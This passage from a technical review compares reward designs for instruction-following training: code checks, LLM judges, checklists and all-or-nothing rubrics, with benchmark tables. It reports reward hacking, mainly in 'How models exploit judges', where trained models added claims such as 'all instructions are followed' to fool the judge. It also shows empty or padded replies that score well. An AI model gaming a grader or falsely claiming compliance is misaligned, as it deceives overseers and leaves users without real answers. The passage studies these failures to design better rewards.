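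Here *C*ₕ is the set of hard directives and *C*ₛ the set of soft ones. The empty reply "Doctor, doctor." passes both programs for the parent's prompt but never mentions urgent care, so it scores 0.5. A calm reply that mentions urgent care first but says "doctor" only once also scores 0.5. With code alone, "Doctor, doctor." scored 1 and the calm reply 0.5.

This improvement depends on the directive about urgent care. If a calm tone were the only soft directive, a judge could reasonably accept "Doctor, doctor." as calm, and the empty reply would earn 1, because the formula for the main reward has no term for the request. One of the paper's prompts, used to produce data for a smaller judge, has the same gap. It tells a model to leave out checks on the task and on the quality of the answer.

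The table compares versions of this reward on Tülu 3 SFT, a checkpoint of Tülu 3 from before preference training. Multi-IF tests directives over several messages and languages, and the scores shown are for the third message. CFBench covers a wide range of directives.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard directives, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
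| QwQ-32B for all directives | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft directives, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard directives, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard directives, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Training with code checks as the only reward raised the IFEval score by 6.3 points but left the CFBench score 4 points below the untrained model's. Most directives in the training prompts are soft, so the reward did not cover them.

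The judge was useful on hard directives even though it counts poorly. When QwQ-32B checked everything, the IFEval score was 2.8 points lower than with the full method and 5.5 points higher than with hard directives unchecked. Counting errors make the reward noisy, but it can still favour better responses on average.

Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is larger but does not reason at length, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. *VerIF* suggests that judging all the soft directives in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. But IFEval contains only hard directives, which code checked in both runs, so some of the gap may be variation between runs. The researchers also used IFEval to choose checkpoints, which probably slightly inflated all the trained models' scores on it.

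Answers to ordinary requests did not get much worse. The AlpacaEval 2 score of Tülu 3 SFT rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while a second model's fell from 16.6 to 15.5. IF-RLVR had lowered the score of a later Tülu checkpoint by more than a third, but that checkpoint started much higher and so had more room to fall.

The soft directives may have helped preserve the quality of the answers. A language model wrote them from finished answers, and one type states the core meaning or focus the response should have. An empty reply is unlikely to satisfy such a directive, so by checking the directive, the judge partly checks the answer even without a separate criterion for it.

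### Training on soft and hard directives separately

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAIF* that soft and hard directives need different kinds of training, because a preference for one tone over another is a matter of degree, whereas JSON is either valid or invalid. They therefore train in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learns from one good answer and three worse ones to each prompt. To get the worse answers, a language model responds to altered prompts: one with half the soft directives removed, one with all of them removed, and one with all of them reversed, so that "formal" becomes "casual". Training raises the probability of choosing the good answer *y*⁺ over the others:

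$$p = \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{r(y_i^-)}} \qquad r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the start, the model is identical to its reference policy, so every *r* is 0 and *p* is 1/4. The second stage is GRPO, with the fraction of hard directives met as the reward.

To test the separation, Hong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both kinds of directive together. The scores are prompt-level strict accuracy.

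| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| Preference training on all directives | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on all directives | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| Both methods in turn, each on all directives | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| Preferences for soft directives, then reinforcement learning for hard | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Using both methods clearly helps, but the evidence for separating the directives is weaker. Separating them scores 2.5 points above the next-best row on IFEval (about 14 prompts) and 3.1 points above it on IFBench (about nine prompts), and each result comes from a single run.

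Neither stage includes answering the request as a criterion, and the prompt for extracting directives again excludes the task and its quality. The first stage compares a good answer with three worse ones that respond to the same request, so the model mainly learns about tone and style. The second stage uses the kind of verifier reward that made other models' answers worse.

Hong and colleagues report that scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded by a judge, rose from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu 3 SFT. This is evidence that the models can still answer ordinary questions, but MT-Bench does not test whether they still give full answers when a prompt has awkward directives.

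### A checklist for every prompt

A developer can go beyond the stated directives by asking what would make a response to this particular prompt fail. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, build their checklists this way:

1. Four models of different sizes answer the prompt, which gives answers of varying quality.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the answers and lists the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance from 0 to 100.
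3. The same large model grades a response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the grade is the average.
4. If a program can check the question exactly, its verdict of 0 or 100 is averaged with the judge's grade.

The score of a response is the weighted average of its grades:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added to every checklist the question of whether the response directly addresses the request without unnecessary material and suits the context. They gave this question the maximum importance of 100.

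Suppose the parent's checklist has five equally weighted questions about the request, tone, urgent care, length and the keyword. The reply "Doctor, doctor." might score 100 on tone, length and the keyword and 0 on the other two, averaging 60. A useful reply that uses "doctor" only once would average 80.

An average still lets other criteria make up for a missing answer. If the prompt had nine format rules, each with the same weight as the question about the request, an empty reply that followed them all would score 90, while a full answer that broke two would score 80.

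Viswanathan and colleagues used the scores to choose the better of two responses to each prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with DPO. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the better response. FollowBench and InFoBench include directives about content and style. The FollowBench score counts only responses that meet every directive. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval contain general requests.

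| How the better response was chosen | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 75.0 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist made the same judge more useful on all five tests. The reward model did much better on AlpacaEval but lowered the FollowBench score, which reflects the tension between satisfying general preferences and following exact instructions. The IFEval scores in the table use loose matching. Under strict matching, the checklist model's score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

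One of the paper's examples shows why a judge may need specific questions. The prompt was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, and one response was a jumble of characters from several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave this response 100, the same score as a correct translation. With a checklist that covered accuracy, the judge gave it 0.

The trained model scored higher when the large model saw varied answers before writing the checklists (77.3 on IFEval and 75.3 on FollowBench) than when it wrote them from the prompt alone (74.3 and 72.8). Without faulty answers to reveal requirements that the prompt left unstated, a checklist can end up repeating the instructions.

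### Requiring every criterion

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) train models with a reward of 1 only if a judge finds that the response meets every criterion in the rubric. A response therefore can't make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

They also built a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, with prompts and rubrics written by experts. In a sample rubric for a request about hiking in the Ozarks, the first criterion is that the response recommends five to eight hikes there. The others cover headings, order, times and changes since the previous message. A response that ignored the request would fail the first criterion, but that criterion is specific to this rubric. The paper doesn't describe a general criterion, applied to every prompt, that the response must answer the request.

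Expert rubrics are too expensive for large training sets, so He and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics and another to grade responses. They then compared rewards on the benchmark, where a response must also meet every criterion to pass.

| Reward | Complex single message | Instructions from earlier messages | System message | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No rubric training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
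| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, partly because it matches how the benchmark scores responses. The row for partial credit is strange, with a large loss in one category and a large gain in another. Swapping the two numbers would make the row look more ordinary and leave the average unchanged.

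A third reward, halfway between the other two, has a reported average of 55.7, but its three category scores (55.7, 53.3 and 49.5) average 52.8. The comparison therefore supports the all-or-nothing reward but gives little evidence of how the other two rank.

Amazon used the same principle in a much longer training process. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained a model with 106 billion parameters on two sets of prompts:

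- About 14,000 single messages, each with two to six directives that Python can check.
- About 13,000 conversations, with an average of 2.7 criteria for the final reply. Python checks the criteria it can, and a judge handles questions such as whether the reply avoids shellfish for a user who mentioned an allergy earlier.

A reply earns a positive reward only if it meets every criterion. This stage raised scores from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, from 45.5 to 62.9 on AdvancedIF, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on MultiChallenge, which tests conversations with several messages. The developers found no clear loss in science or mathematics.

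Chang and colleagues include only what a response must do in their rubrics. When they also included optional criteria, around ten per prompt, the model began to write long, redundant answers to cover as many criteria as possible. The optional criteria had in effect become requirements, and longer answers had more chances to meet them. Criteria meant to improve the answers made them worse, though the report describes this as an observation and gives no quality score for it.

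When training used only the necessary criteria, responses shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of more precise instruction following. They may be right, but responses also get shorter when a model leaves out content, and the single-message prompts have no criterion that checks whether the response answers the request.

The final stage of training used a reward model to improve open-ended answers, partly because no earlier stage had explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content. This stage raised the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6 to 53.0. The lower score is not evidence that the rubric stage hurt creative writing, because several other stages came after the rubric stage and before the final one, and the developers did not report the score from before those stages.

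### Scoring the answer as a whole

A response can meet every separate criterion and still be poor. For example, advice about a child's fever could have a calm tone, mention urgent care and use the right words, but be so badly organized that the parent cannot tell what to do. Weng and colleagues therefore combine a rubric with a score for the whole answer.

GPT-5 writes the rubric once for each prompt, before training. A judge then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and their weighted average is the rubric score *s*ᵣ. The judge also rates the whole response from 0 to 10, which gives *s*_g after division by 10. Code gives *s*_c, the share of checkable directives that the response meets. The reward is

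$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

If the prompt has no checkable directives, *s*_c drops out and the 2 becomes 1.

The whole-answer score is therefore the main part of the reward that covers whether a response answers the request, though rubric criteria can cover this too. α starts at 1, which makes the whole-answer score a third of the reward. Its share falls to a fifth halfway through the 800 steps and to zero at the end. Weng and colleagues reason that responses to the same prompt become similar in overall quality as training goes on, so this score stops distinguishing between them. But it is also the part of the reward most likely to penalize an answer that satisfies the criteria without being useful, and it disappears when the model has had the most practice at satisfying them. Weng and colleagues did not test other schedules.

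They did test the components separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. WritingBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade longer pieces of writing.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Whole-answer score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and whole-answer score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, whole-answer score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The rubric was much more useful for writing than a single overall score, and combining the two helped only slightly more. Adding code checks raised the IFEval score by 3.5 points without harming the writing.

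The full reward also improved three other models on both instruction-following and writing tests. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. Training on verifiers alone had raised IFBench scores but made the answers worse. These results show that a mixed reward can improve both instruction following and writing, but the two benchmarks use different prompts, so the quality of the IFBench responses could still have fallen.

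Rubrics alone may not be enough for exact instructions. Weng and colleagues also tested Rubicon-Preview, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that another team had trained with rubric rewards. It scored 8.6 points higher than the original on Arena-Hard v2 but 2.7 lower on IFEval and 2.2 lower on IFBench. Weng and colleagues' own version improved on all three. The two teams used different data, so the rubrics are only one possible reason for the difference.

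### How models exploit judges

Unlike a word counter, a judge can be swayed by a response's claims about itself. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found that the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. They added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd material such as long self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with its last sentence intact.

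The researchers report that these criteria solved the problem in their experiments. The criteria are part of the reward and penalise two tricks the researchers had seen, but a model may find others. Training the judge on human verdicts also made it harder to fool.

The training curves in *VerIF* may show something similar. Reward rose more when it came only from the judge than when it came only from code, and *VerIF* suggests that a judge may be easier to satisfy without real improvement. The difference could also arise because hard directives are more difficult to learn.

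Even an honest response can get the wrong verdict. The trained judge reached an F1 score of 0.728 against the verdicts of human experts, up from 0.515 before training. OpenAI's o3-mini, which grades the benchmark, reached 0.723. Requiring every criterion can magnify such errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, independently of each other, a perfect response to a prompt with seven criteria earns its reward only

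$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

or 70% of the time.

Verdicts on the same response can also change when it is scored again. Weng and colleagues scored the same responses ten times and measured how often a response's advantage changed sign, which would make training encourage the response in one run and discourage it in another. The sign changed in 18.6% of cases without code and 11.8% with code.

GRPO's rescaling amplifies such noise, just as it gives even a tiny bonus a strong effect. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but do not divide by its standard deviation.

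### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A judge with a rubric can miss an obvious failure if no criterion mentions it. The model that He and colleagues trained to write rubrics reached an F1 score of 0.79 when they compared its criteria with those of experts. If it finds 79% of the experts' criteria and misses each one independently, the chance that it finds all seven in a typical rubric is

$$0.79^7 \approx 0.19$$

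so about four rubrics in five would lack something that an expert considered necessary. The true share may be lower, since omissions probably cluster in difficult prompts.

A rubric for the parent's prompt might check that the reply mentions urgent care first, but not that it says to go now. A reply that begins "Urgent care is rarely needed" would then pass. An all-or-nothing reward wouldn't prevent this, because it only requires the reply to meet the criteria in the rubric. A judge that evaluates the whole answer might detect the problem, which is a reason to keep using one until the end of training.

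Results also depend on which model writes the rubrics. When Weng and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B instead of GPT-5 to write the rubrics, rubrics alone ranked responses less accurately, and their score on RewardBench v2 fell from 77.0 to 75.0. With code and the whole-answer score included, the drop was only 0.6 points, so these other signals made up for most of the loss.

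### What judging costs

Scoring responses with a judge can take longer than the rest of training. In *VerIF*, QwQ-32B needed about 180 seconds on eight GPUs to score a batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's evaluations. The smaller judge needed 120 seconds on one GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the model trained with QwQ-32B.

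Viswanathan and colleagues spent 92 hours on eight GPUs grading the responses and about three hours training each model. Asking the judge for five grades instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench stayed about the same, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for instructions about content and situation.

Running the judge while the model writes other responses can avoid much of the delay the judge adds. Weng and colleagues' training steps took 313 seconds each with a rule-based reward, 563 with a judge that waited for the responses, and 449 with one that worked in parallel. A faster judge reduced this to 337 seconds, only 7.7% more than the rule-based reward. However, the judge ran on 16 additional GPUs, so this saved time more than it saved computation.

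### Matching the checker to the directive

| What needs checking | Example | Suitable checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, exact words and fixed formats | At most 80 words | Code | Accepts text that says nothing |
| Tone, style and audience | A calm reply | A judge with one narrow question | Verdicts vary, and models can learn to mislead it |
| Content specific to the prompt | Urgent care first for a young baby | A rubric criterion | The rubric may omit or misstate it |
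| The request itself | Useful advice about the fever | A judge whose approval is required for any reward | May expect more than the directives allow |

Code is a poor way to check an instruction that it can only approximate. In the Spanish example, the checklist's code gave the meaningless translation a score of 100, while the judge with the checklist gave it 0. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, adding code to the judge lowered its FollowBench score from 55.3 to 51.7.

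Some directives need both code and a judge. For "give exactly three signs of dehydration", code can count the items in a list, but it cannot determine whether "drink more water" is a sign or a remedy. A judge can label each item as a sign or not, and code can then count the signs.
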